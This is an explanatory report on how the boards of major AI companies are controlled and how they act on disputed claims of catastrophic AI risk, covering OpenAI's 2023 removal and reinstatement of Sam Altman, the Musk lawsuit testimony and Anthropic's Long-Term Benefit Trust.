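# How the boards of AI companies act on disputed claims of catastrophic risk

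## Who decides at an AI company, and what makes a risk claim contested

A board of directors has legal authority over a company and appoints and removes its chief executive. A handful of boards oversee the firms that build the most capable AI systems: OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google's parent Alphabet (Gemini), Meta, Microsoft, and SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026. Some researchers, including people who work at these firms, believe that such systems carry a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of very large harm to the public, such as mass deaths or loss of human control over the systems. Others think the danger is remote or badly described. Directors have to run a company while this disagreement continues. At OpenAI and Anthropic, someone other than the investors chooses most or all of the directors, because the founders expected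 safety and profit to conflict.

### How authority runs in a company

In the textbook arrangement, directors answer to the stockholders who elect them. The directors appoint the chief executive, who hires everyone else and runs the business. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how this works at a typical technology startup, where venture capital firms get board seats in return for their investment. These firms often hold most of the votes too, and through the board they can hire and fire senior managers, approve the budget and push for a sale.

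Directors are supposed to judge executives' plans, but most of what they know about a model comes from those same executives. Directors work part-time. The twelve nominees in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document a company sends to stockholders before they vote, include the chief executives of Stripe, DoorDash and the Ultimate Fighting Championship. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that its board met eight times in 2025, and that the Risk and Compliance Committee it set up that October met once. The committee may investigate anything it chooses, with full access to the company's books, facilities and employees, but it routinely relies on regular updates from management.

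What directors are supposed to aim at depends on the company's legal form, and three forms matter here.

An ordinary corporation is a for-profit company owned by its stockholders. Its directors owe loyalty to the company and its stockholders, and in practice they try to raise the stock's value over time.

A nonprofit has no owners and may not hand out its surplus as profit. Its directors serve a stated purpose, and the state attorney general can take them to court if they abandon it.

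A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that the PBC form lets directors weigh wider harms when they decide whether to deploy a system. The *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) from the Not For Private Gain campaign points out that OpenAI's directors face a stricter rule, because they must consider only the mission when they make safety and security decisions.

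Companies can switch between these forms. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and turned the subsidiary into a PBC in October 2025, according to the company's *Our structure*. xAI went the other way, becoming an ordinary corporation after about a year as a Nevada PBC, according to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a set of slides from a conference in Hamburg. According to the same slides, legal form determines who has authority over safety but not how they use it.

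### What makes a risk claim contested

A claim of catastrophic risk is contested when informed people disagree about it and past accidents cannot settle the disagreement. One example is the claim that a new model would materially help someone make a biological weapon. A developer can test this by giving the model virology exam questions or asking it to find the fault in a laboratory procedure. It can also give one group of novices the model and another group only the internet, then compare how far each gets with a harmless stand-in task.

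Tests of whether an AI model helps people build biological weapons are indirect. Nobody can ethically let volunteers build a weapon, so someone has to judge how far a result with a harmless microbe carries over to a lethal one. Careful people can draw opposite conclusions from the same test scores. One biologist may hold that knowledge is the scarce ingredient, so a model that supplies it removes the main barrier. Another may answer that the hard parts are hands-on skill, materials and the ability to avoid detection, and that a chatbot provides none of them. They may also disagree about whether a model helps "materially", because that depends on what it is compared with, such as a search engine, textbooks or a rival's model already on sale.

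Accident records eventually settle disputes about most dangers. Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, so claims about the safety of flying can be checked against a great deal of data. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, and a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is *p* every year, independent of other years. The chance of *n* years in a row without one is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Three such years rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only values of *p* above about 63%, since 0.37 cubed is roughly 0.05. Ruling out values above 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

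Even that is generous, because the formula assumes the system stays the same from year to year, while AI companies release more capable models every few months. Years without an accident are therefore weak evidence about the next model, even if they are decent evidence about the old ones. But a fear with no accidents behind it may also be wrong, so it is reasonable for a director to ask for proof.

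Directors cannot avoid deciding on a disputed risk claim, because continuing as before is also a decision. Suppose that delaying a model's release would cost $1 billion, and would prevent $1 trillion of harm if a catastrophe would otherwise occur. On expected cost alone, the delay is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 in 1,000. An adviser who puts the chance at 1 in 100 should therefore favor delay, while one who puts it at 1 in 100,000 should favor release. These figures are invented, but directors do face this kind of disagreement, and they have no record of accidents from which to judge which adviser to believe.

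Holding back a model loses the company revenue and leaves users without a useful tool. A less careful competitor may also take the lead, in which case the public gains little safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. A board that stops a harmless model also loses credibility that it may need later. But releasing a dangerous model can do permanent harm, because nobody can undo mass deaths. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose files it has published for anyone to download.

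A contested claim can bear on five kinds of decision:

- Releasing a model, or declining to.
- Restricting it, for instance by selling it only to vetted customers or blocking certain requests.
- Delaying the training of the next model. This comes early, before anyone can test the abilities in dispute.
- Stopping a project altogether.
- Removing the chief executive.

Removing the chief executive is the only decision that belongs to the board at nearly every company. Executives make the other decisions unless a rule sends them to the board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, although a committee of the nonprofit has authority to halt the release. It is less clear who decides at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker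 he had seen no explicit mandate that such a decision go to the board. A board that distrusts its managers and has no such rule is left with its bluntest option, removing the chief executive. OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back as chief executive within five days.

### Who controls the boards in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both separated control of the board from financial ownership. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, held 26% of OpenAI's for-profit company when the new structure took effect, but its special voting rights let it appoint and replace every director. Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% carries no such power. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors through a class of stock that pays nothing. A company owned by the founders holds 50.1%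 of the vote on general stockholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the for-profit company, so they are in effect supervising themselves. One exception is Paul Christiano, a researcher on how to make AI systems act as people intend. The Foundation appointed him to its board and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026, but at the company he is only a non-voting observer. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule its Trust, and that the Trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

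Founders hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX. Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares ten and its Class C shares none. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together cast about 53% of all votes through their Class B shares. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than 61% of the votes at Meta with about 14% of the economic interest, according to the stockholder proposal in *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a page run by PRI, a network of institutional investors. Elon Musk had 85% of the voting power at SpaceX before its share offering, according to Fortune's *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus* (2026). Under the terms in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Musk elects a majority of the board through his Class B shares, and he also fills the remaining seats for as long as he holds most of the combined vote.

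Alphabet describes seven of its ten directors as independent, and Meta describes eleven of its twelve that way. The term refers only to a director's ties to the company, so a director who owes the seat to the founder's votes can still qualify.

Alphabet's board has five standing committees, and none is dedicated to AI safety. The Risk and Compliance Committee covers legal, policy, reputational and operational risk. When a stockholder proposed specific board oversight of AI in 2026, the directors recommended voting against it. They argued that the whole board is already responsible for AI risk and has the technical depth to oversee it. The argument has some merit, since the chair, John Hennessy, is a computer scientist with a Turing Award. But expertise does not give directors the power to resist stockholders, who may remove them with or without cause. The proposal failed in June, along with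 the nine other stockholder proposals on the ballot.

Meta reorganized its board committees in 2025 and now has one for audit and privacy and another for risk and strategy, which oversees "core strategic business risks and opportunities". In their letter to stockholders, the directors mention developing frontier models as a matter of strategy and investment, while the safety passages are about young users and abuse on Meta's platforms.

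Microsoft has no controlling founder, and its stockholders at large elect the board. Management runs most of the company's processes for handling AI risk. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* describes a Responsible AI Council, led by two senior executives, that meets quarterly and reports to a board committee through the chief executive. Reviewers of sensitive uses have received more than 900 submissions, some of which reached the chief executive. Under this reporting line, the directors learn of this work through the chief executive, who is also the person they would have to overrule.

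| Company | Who controls the board | Body that exists to protect a safety mission |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every director | The Foundation, through its Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; the founders' vote decides the other three | The Trust, whose mission is public benefit broadly |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, with a majority of votes | None; the full board answers for AI risk |
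| Meta | Zuckerberg, with a majority of votes | None with a say in choosing directors |
| Microsoft | Stockholders at large | None with a say in choosing directors; *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* lists a management council that reports to a board committee |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Musk, with a majority of votes | None with a say in choosing directors |

People who study these arrangements disagree about whether those in the top two rows of the table are worth much. Some believe that mission-appointed directors, who are chosen by a body that serves the company's mission rather than by investors, can hold a company to its purpose even when that conflicts with making money. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, presents the version of this idea developed by the Trust's designers. Skeptics reply that investors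 and staff will prevail whatever the charter provides, because the company cannot run without their money and work. Others worry that mission-appointed directors may act clumsily on a weak claim and make safety worse. Some would rather have legislators and regulators make these decisions than any board. Much of the disagreement is about what the law lets directors give up for safety, who can actually stop a release, what executives tell the board, and how much evidence directors should want before they act.

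## OpenAI's removal and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

People on every side of the argument about AI boards cite OpenAI's removal and reinstatement of Sam Altman as chief executive. The company's directors announced his removal on Friday, November 17, 2023. By the following Wednesday he had the job back, and three of the four directors who removed him were leaving the board. The directors explained very little at the time. Much of the detail came out after Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns a competitor, sued the company in 2024 and lawyers questioned the people involved under oath.

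### The board and the case against Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board at the time governed the whole organization, including its for-profit subsidiary. Three of the six directors worked at the company: Altman; the president, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three, who held no stock in it, were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Directors chose their own successors, so investors could not vote to replace them. Sutskever joined the three outside directors to form the four-vote majority that removed Altman.

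Sutskever also made the case against Altman to the outside directors. Toner testified that the decision began when Sutskever confided his concerns about Altman, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Lawyers in Musk's suit questioned Sutskever in October 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he recalls that the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. In a 52-page memo, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo to the three outside directors as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. If Altman had learned of the discussions, Sutskever said, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He criticized Brockman in a second memo.

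Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had checked little of what she told him. The memo included a story about why Altman had left Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run. Sutskever had heard it from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He didn't check a similar story about Brockman with Brockman either. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He told the lawyers he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

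Press reports of the trial make the memo sound more thorough than this. Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* reported that Sutskever spent about a year gathering evidence. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported only that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, which fits the deposition better.

### From Friday to Wednesday

An automated summary of The Verge's trial coverage, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, dates the board's vote to remove Altman to Thursday, November 16. The next day OpenAI (2023) announced that he was leaving because he was "not consistently candid" with the board, which had hindered its work. The announcement gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman, who was to lose the chair but stay on as president, resigned within hours. Three more people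 left that day, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

By Saturday, unnamed sources were telling reporters that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, wanted Altman and Brockman back. The directors also had the more drastic option of merging OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. In his deposition, Sutskever described talks about a merger after the firing. Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement", but the companies did not merge.

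Murati, whom the board had just put in charge, began working to bring Altman back. On Sunday the board replaced her as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, who used to run the video-streaming service Twitch. Late that night Microsoft, which had pledged to invest $13 billion in OpenAI, said it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run their own research group (Fortune, 2023).

On Monday most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter to the board, threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. They also wanted two new lead independent directors, and suggested Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Will Hurd. Fan and Nguyen quote the signers as telling the directors that they "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". The signers added that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who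 had voted for the removal announced three days earlier. He testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed.

Accounts differ on how many people signed. Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 of 700 employees, and Fortune reported 700 signatures. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese article that relays a Bloomberg report, gives more than 700 of about 770, and the summary of The Verge's coverage gives more than 750. These figures are compatible if people kept signing after the first counts and 700 was only a rough figure for staff size. By any of these counts, at least nine in ten employees signed.

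Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return, and by Wednesday he was chief executive again. The new board was Taylor as chair, former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first. Shear, who had been chief executive for about two days, called the outcome the one that "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved". A week later OpenAI published Altman's message to staff, in which he noted that the company had not lost a single employee or customer. Microsoft got a non-voting observer on the new board.

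### What the directors say they did not know

At the trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, the jury watched recorded testimony from Toner, McCauley and Murati. Toner and McCauley, the two former directors, said the board could not do its job because it could not rely on what Altman told it. Three incidents came up, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The best-supported complaint concerns the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner testified that the board learned of it through social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, noted that Toner saw screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because the board was often poorly informed. McCauley made the same complaint, as did Shivon Zilis, another former director, who said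 the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis is hardly neutral, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, but Toner and McCauley have no such tie. The launch happened almost a year before the board acted, so it helps explain why the directors distrusted Altman but not why they removed him that week.

The second incident took place in India, where Microsoft released a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 through its Bing search engine before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. This board was an internal panel that reviewed models before release, separate from the board of directors. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the release among the warning signs that led the directors to remove Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021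 to 2024, described the episode to the jury. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she objected to the precedent because the company would need reliable habits by the time its models became more powerful. Because Microsoft released the model, the incident is weaker evidence about Altman's honesty than about OpenAI's ability to enforce the review.

The third concerns a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided the model did not have to go before the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. She had gone to Jason Kwon, who headed the department, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. Murati called this a "misalignment" between the two men.

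This is the most serious of the three incidents because it involves a statement to a senior colleague about a safety check. Murati spoke to both men herself, but the directors received her account at second or third hand. Sutskever included the incident in his memo based on Murati's screenshots and did not ask Kwon about it. In the deposition, he said he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had eventually gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to, though he had thought he knew at the time.

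Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued at trial that Altman had released the model without a review. Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, to assume this was true. Schizer replied that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe, according to Piedmont Exedra. This is a reasonable view of a board's duty, but Schizer's answer is not evidence that Altman released the model without a review.

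McCauley also raised Altman's failure to disclose possible conflicts of interest and a dispute over Toner's board seat. In October 2023 Toner had published a paper that some at OpenAI read as criticizing the company and praising Anthropic. TechCrunch reports that Altman misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed. The paper annoyed Sutskever as well as Altman. Sutskever considered it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a serving director, and had told Altman at one point that he would support Toner's departure.

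Altman took the stand on May 12, 2026, and denied being dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said. When Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered, "I believe so." Asked whether people he had done business with had called him a liar, he said, "I have heard people say that." The answers that the Associated Press and Bloomberg reported concern his character in general. Neither outlet reported a response to the detailed accusations about ChatGPT's launch or the safety review, so the public has only his broad denial on those points.

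### Whether safety was the motive

Why the directors removed Altman matters for the wider debate. His removal is a case of a board acting on a contested risk claim only if they did it because they thought OpenAI's technology was becoming dangerous. They may instead have been tired of an evasive chief executive, which could happen at any company.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the removal. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the removal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors. It found that their decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the November 17 announcement had described their reasons accurately.

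No other investigator is known to have had this much access. But WilmerHale worked for a committee of two, Taylor and Summers, who had both joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. OpenAI did not publish the report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted. Outsiders therefore cannot check how the lawyers reached their conclusion or what they counted as a product safety concern. The firm also finished more than a year before Sutskever testified under oath. It partly supported the old board, concluding that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

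Murati's testimony mostly supports the law firm. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her complaint that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said he was "creating chaos" and undermining her in her job. Murati worked with Altman every day and knew what he had told her, so her testimony is good evidence of what troubled her. She was not a director, however, and evidently did not know all the board's reasons for firing him, since she pressed it for a fuller explanation. Her testimony is therefore only indirect evidence of why the directors voted as they did.

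The directors' own accounts are the best evidence of their reasons, though they gave them more than two years later and had been on the losing side. Toner said there was "no one single cause" and described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley gave much the same reasons, saying, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." She added that these doubts were growing just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever went further and called Altman's conduct "not conducive to safe AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, the better-than-human AI that OpenAI was trying to build. This matches earlier press reports, repeated in Fortune (2024), that Sutskever had raised alarms about Altman neglecting the risks of AI.

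Fried and Reiter, two researchers at Harvard Law School, reach a different conclusion from WilmerHale's. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026), they write that the directors acted "apparently at least in part" because they believed OpenAI's safety mission demanded it. This hedged claim is about as strong as the public record then allowed, since they had no inside access and their paper is dated May 3, 2026, a few days before the jury heard from Murati, Toner and McCauley.

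When OpenAI's lawyers questioned Sutskever, they explored whether Toner had favored a competitor, Anthropic. They asked about her past association with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, and its links to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei. Together with the merger talks and the paper's praise of Anthropic, these connections could suggest such a bias. But Sutskever knew only vaguely of them, and they do not show that Toner acted on them. They also could not explain the other three directors' votes.

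WilmerHale and Fried and Reiter are probably both right, because "safety" can mean two things here. In the reported testimony, no director claimed that a particular model was too dangerous to release. In that sense there was no safety dispute, and the directors never had to choose between experts who disagreed about a danger. But two of the three incidents concerned safety reviews, and the board could do its job of making sure that a powerful technology benefited humanity only if its chief executive kept it informed. According to Lopatto, Toner told the court that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test them for safety. Directors who cannot settle a risk claim by testing have to rely heavily on the honesty of whoever reports to them. The four directors acted over whether they could rely on what their chief executive told them, before they faced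 any decision about a catastrophic risk.

### Why the board lost

WilmerHale concluded that the directors had the authority to dismiss Altman. They still agreed to reinstate him, although nobody had the legal power to remove them from the board.

The directors' trouble began with the announcement, which accused Altman of dishonesty without giving evidence. Employees who admired him had no reason to believe it. The directors may have wanted to protect their sources, since much of their evidence came from an executive who was still at the company. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees with a different explanation, that there had been "an evil coup".

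One answer the directors did give probably made matters worse. Sutskever described a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the company's mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission. This is a defensible reading of the nonprofit's purpose, because the directors' duty was to benefit humanity, not to preserve the company. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but he was sure this was not such a case. Whether or not she was right, her answer gave the executives no reason to side with the board.

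The directors had also lined up almost no support. WilmerHale found that they acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to respond. They expected the removal to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize OpenAI. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Brockman said that Murati was the only member of management who knew in advance, and she proved an unreliable ally. According to the summary of The Verge's coverage, Murati privately supported the decision at first while also discussing a possible return with Altman. Toner remarked that Murati had been waiting to see which side would prevail, without realizing that her own choice would decide it.

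Secrecy made sense given what the directors believed about Altman. If he really could shut down such discussions, advance notice would have given him time to do it. But keeping the plan from Altman meant keeping it from nearly everyone else, so the directors had to start persuading people after they had removed him.

A collapse of OpenAI would also have put employees' money at risk, because the company was about to hold a tender offer in which they could sell some of their shares for cash. Some legal scholars see the episode as an example of a general rule that staff who own stock will favor profit over a mission. The tender offer gave employees a financial motive, but it doesn't show how many of them acted on it. Sutskever held equity and signed the letter, and he testified that he was not worried about losing the equity. Employees could also sign without thinking the directors were wrong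 about Altman. Someone who cared about safety might have reasoned that if everyone moved to Microsoft, the same research would continue with no nonprofit board above it.

Murati told the court that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". At a conference in June 2026, she said it would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly.

Microsoft made the staff's threat credible. It had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied computing power to run its models (O'Brien, 2023). Microsoft said publicly that the partnership would continue, but once it had hired Altman and Brockman and promised jobs to everyone else, it could carry on the work without OpenAI's board. If the directors had held out, they would have been left with few employees and would still have needed Microsoft's computers. McCauley testified that the directors reversed course when staff began to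 side with Altman and Microsoft worked to restore the status quo.

The new board's first reforms, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers, addressed some of the old board's complaints. The new board also gave Altman back his seat in March 2024. Campbell, the former safety employee, testified that she was concerned because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Fried and Reiter argue that removing Altman set back the old directors' own cause.

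### The verdict in Musk's suit

Musk sued over a different grievance, claiming that Altman and Brockman, with Microsoft's help, had breached a charitable trust and enriched themselves by turning a nonprofit into a profit-making business. He asked the court to remove both men from their posts and undo the for-profit conversion. The events of November 2023 were introduced as evidence about Altman's honesty and about whether the nonprofit still controlled the company.

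On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) gives the time limit as three years. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with its finding and dismissed the case, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. One of Musk's lawyers said he would appeal.

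The jurors decided the case on timing, so they did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. They also never reached the claim against Microsoft, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains. They did not decide whether Altman had misled his directors or whether the directors were right to remove him. A victory for Musk might not have answered those questions either, since his claims concerned what became of a charity's assets. The trial added only sworn testimony to the history of the removal, most of it from witnesses who had lost their seats because of it or left to start their own companies.

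## The case for directors chosen to protect a mission, and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI's directors lost in 2023 even though investors had no vote over their seats. Supporters of mission-appointed directors still think the idea is right, because investors collect the profit from releasing a model, while a catastrophe would fall mostly on people who own no stock in the company. They argue that directors who answer only to investors will therefore tend to accept dangers that the public would refuse. They propose that people with no money in the company choose most of the directors.

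Anthropic made this argument in 2023, when it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The argument relied on the economic idea of an externality, which is a deal's cost or benefit to someone who never agreed to it. Factory pollution is the usual example, and Anthropic added the risks that banks pose to the financial system and weapons makers to national security. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over such costs, but the general public has no contract with it and so cannot charge for a danger or pay for a benefit. Anthropic argued that the larger these externalities are, the less likely ordinary corporate governance is to serve the people affected. It thought AI's externalities might be larger than any before, and that the laws and customs restraining other hazardous businesses had not yet adapted to AI.

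In an ordinary company, only stockholders can remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors in stock. These pressures to favor stockholders remain when a company becomes a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's directors could lawfully put the public's safety ahead of some profit, but without the Trust, nobody representing the public could replace them if they didn't. The Trust is supposed to fill that gap, because directors who owe their seats to the trustees have a reason to care about what the trustees care about.

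Anthropic considers safety and profit mostly compatible, since research on the safety of leading models requires building such models, and that takes revenue. The founders' lawyers, who helped design the Trust, described the same belief in an article for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They were John Morley of Yale Law School and David Berger and Amy Simmerman of the firm Wilson Sonsini. The company expected trustees to stay out of ordinary business and focus on rare decisions with extreme stakes. One of its examples was making sure that executives have a reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, rather than putting a quick launch above everything else.

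### A worked example

Suppose that releasing a model would earn a company $5 billion but carry a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs the world $10 trillion. Stockholders can lose at most $1 trillion of that, the value of their shares. These figures are invented, but the $1 trillion is realistic, since a funding round in May 2026 valued Anthropic at $965 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

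A director who counts only the stockholders' losses multiplies 0.1% by $1 trillion and gets an expected loss of $1 billion. The release earns $5 billion, so this director votes for it. A director who counts everyone's losses multiplies 0.1% by $10 trillion, gets an expected loss of $10 billion, and votes to hold the model back. The two have read the same reports and believe the same probability, but they vote differently because they differ on whose losses to count.

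They would agree if the probability were much lower or much higher:

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss to stockholders | Expected harm to everyone | Director who counts stockholders' losses | Director who counts everyone's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.1 billion | $1 billion | Release | Release |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | $10 billion | Release | Hold back |
| 1% | $10 billion | $100 billion | Hold back | Hold back |

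The release breaks even for the public when the chance of catastrophe is 0.05%, since $5 billion is 0.05% of $10 trillion. It breaks even for stockholders at 0.5%, which is ten times higher. Changing who elects the directors affects the decision only when the probability lies between those two figures.

Disputed risk estimates are a problem for this argument. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.02% and another at 0.2%, a director who cares about everyone should release the model on the first estimate and hold it back on the second. No accident record can show which expert is right. A mission-appointed director has better reasons to weigh the harm properly, but knows no more than other directors about how likely it is.

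The example also leaves out what users gain. If the model were worth another $15 billion to them, the public's break-even point would rise to 0.2%, and at a 0.1% risk both directors would vote for release. Anthropic counts such benefits as externalities, so by its own reasoning a director appointed to protect the mission should sometimes favor a release more strongly than an investor would.

A better objection is that investors are part of the public too, so for the very worst outcomes their interests are closer to everyone else's than the example suggests. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the stockholders, and a pension fund with shares in thousands of companies would lose money on all of them. But a board usually hears from investors about the value of its own company's stock, and most of the people at risk have no vote.

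### How the Trust works

Anthropic wrote an early version of the Trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so in the meantime the company had lawyers look for weaknesses and redesign it. The redesigned Trust took effect when Anthropic closed its third major funding round and amended its charter to create Class T stock, a new kind of share for the Trust alone.

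Most trusts exist for named people, such as someone's children. Delaware also allows purpose trusts, which trustees run to achieve an aim. Anthropic's trust is of this kind, and its aim matches the company's own, which includes the interests of stockholders. Morley and his co-authors explain that trustees must see that the company combines its pursuit of profit with its mission and with the interests of those it affects. Trustees who tried to block every risky but profitable product would have trouble justifying that under their instructions. The company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. Morley and his co-authors do not mention any way for members of the public to enforce it.

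The trust has five voting trustees and one administrative trustee, a Delaware institution with the narrow job of keeping the arrangement under Delaware law. Anthropic's board picked the first five voting trustees after a year-long search, and since then the trustees have chosen their own successors. They serve one-year terms so that their colleagues regularly reconsider them. Under the 2023 terms, they had to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new trustees. They could also ask the company for information, with some exceptions.

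The rules for choosing trustees after the offering are similar. According to the summary of the final prospectus in Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the sitting trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after giving advance notice to the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. Terms still last a year, and trustees may renew them without limit. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to do the committee's work, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls, and the Trust's power over the board puts Anthropic in that category. Advance notice gives Amodei much less power than a veto would, but it means that management hears about a new trustee before the appointment.

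Anthropic says that its trustees hold no equity in the company. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three days before the offering closed, describes the trustees as "financially disinterested" but does not apply the phrase to the directors they elect. The argument from uneven costs therefore applies indirectly, because people without stock choose the directors, who make the decisions.

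The Trust's one hard power is to elect and remove directors. Under the original plan, it would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed and the company raised more money. The board later grew to seven, and since February 2026 the Trust has had the right to elect four. Zinner notes that one of those four seats needs an additional approval. The Trust can therefore fill only three of the seven seats on its own, one short of a majority. How much this matters depends on who must approve the fourth director and how readily they would refuse.

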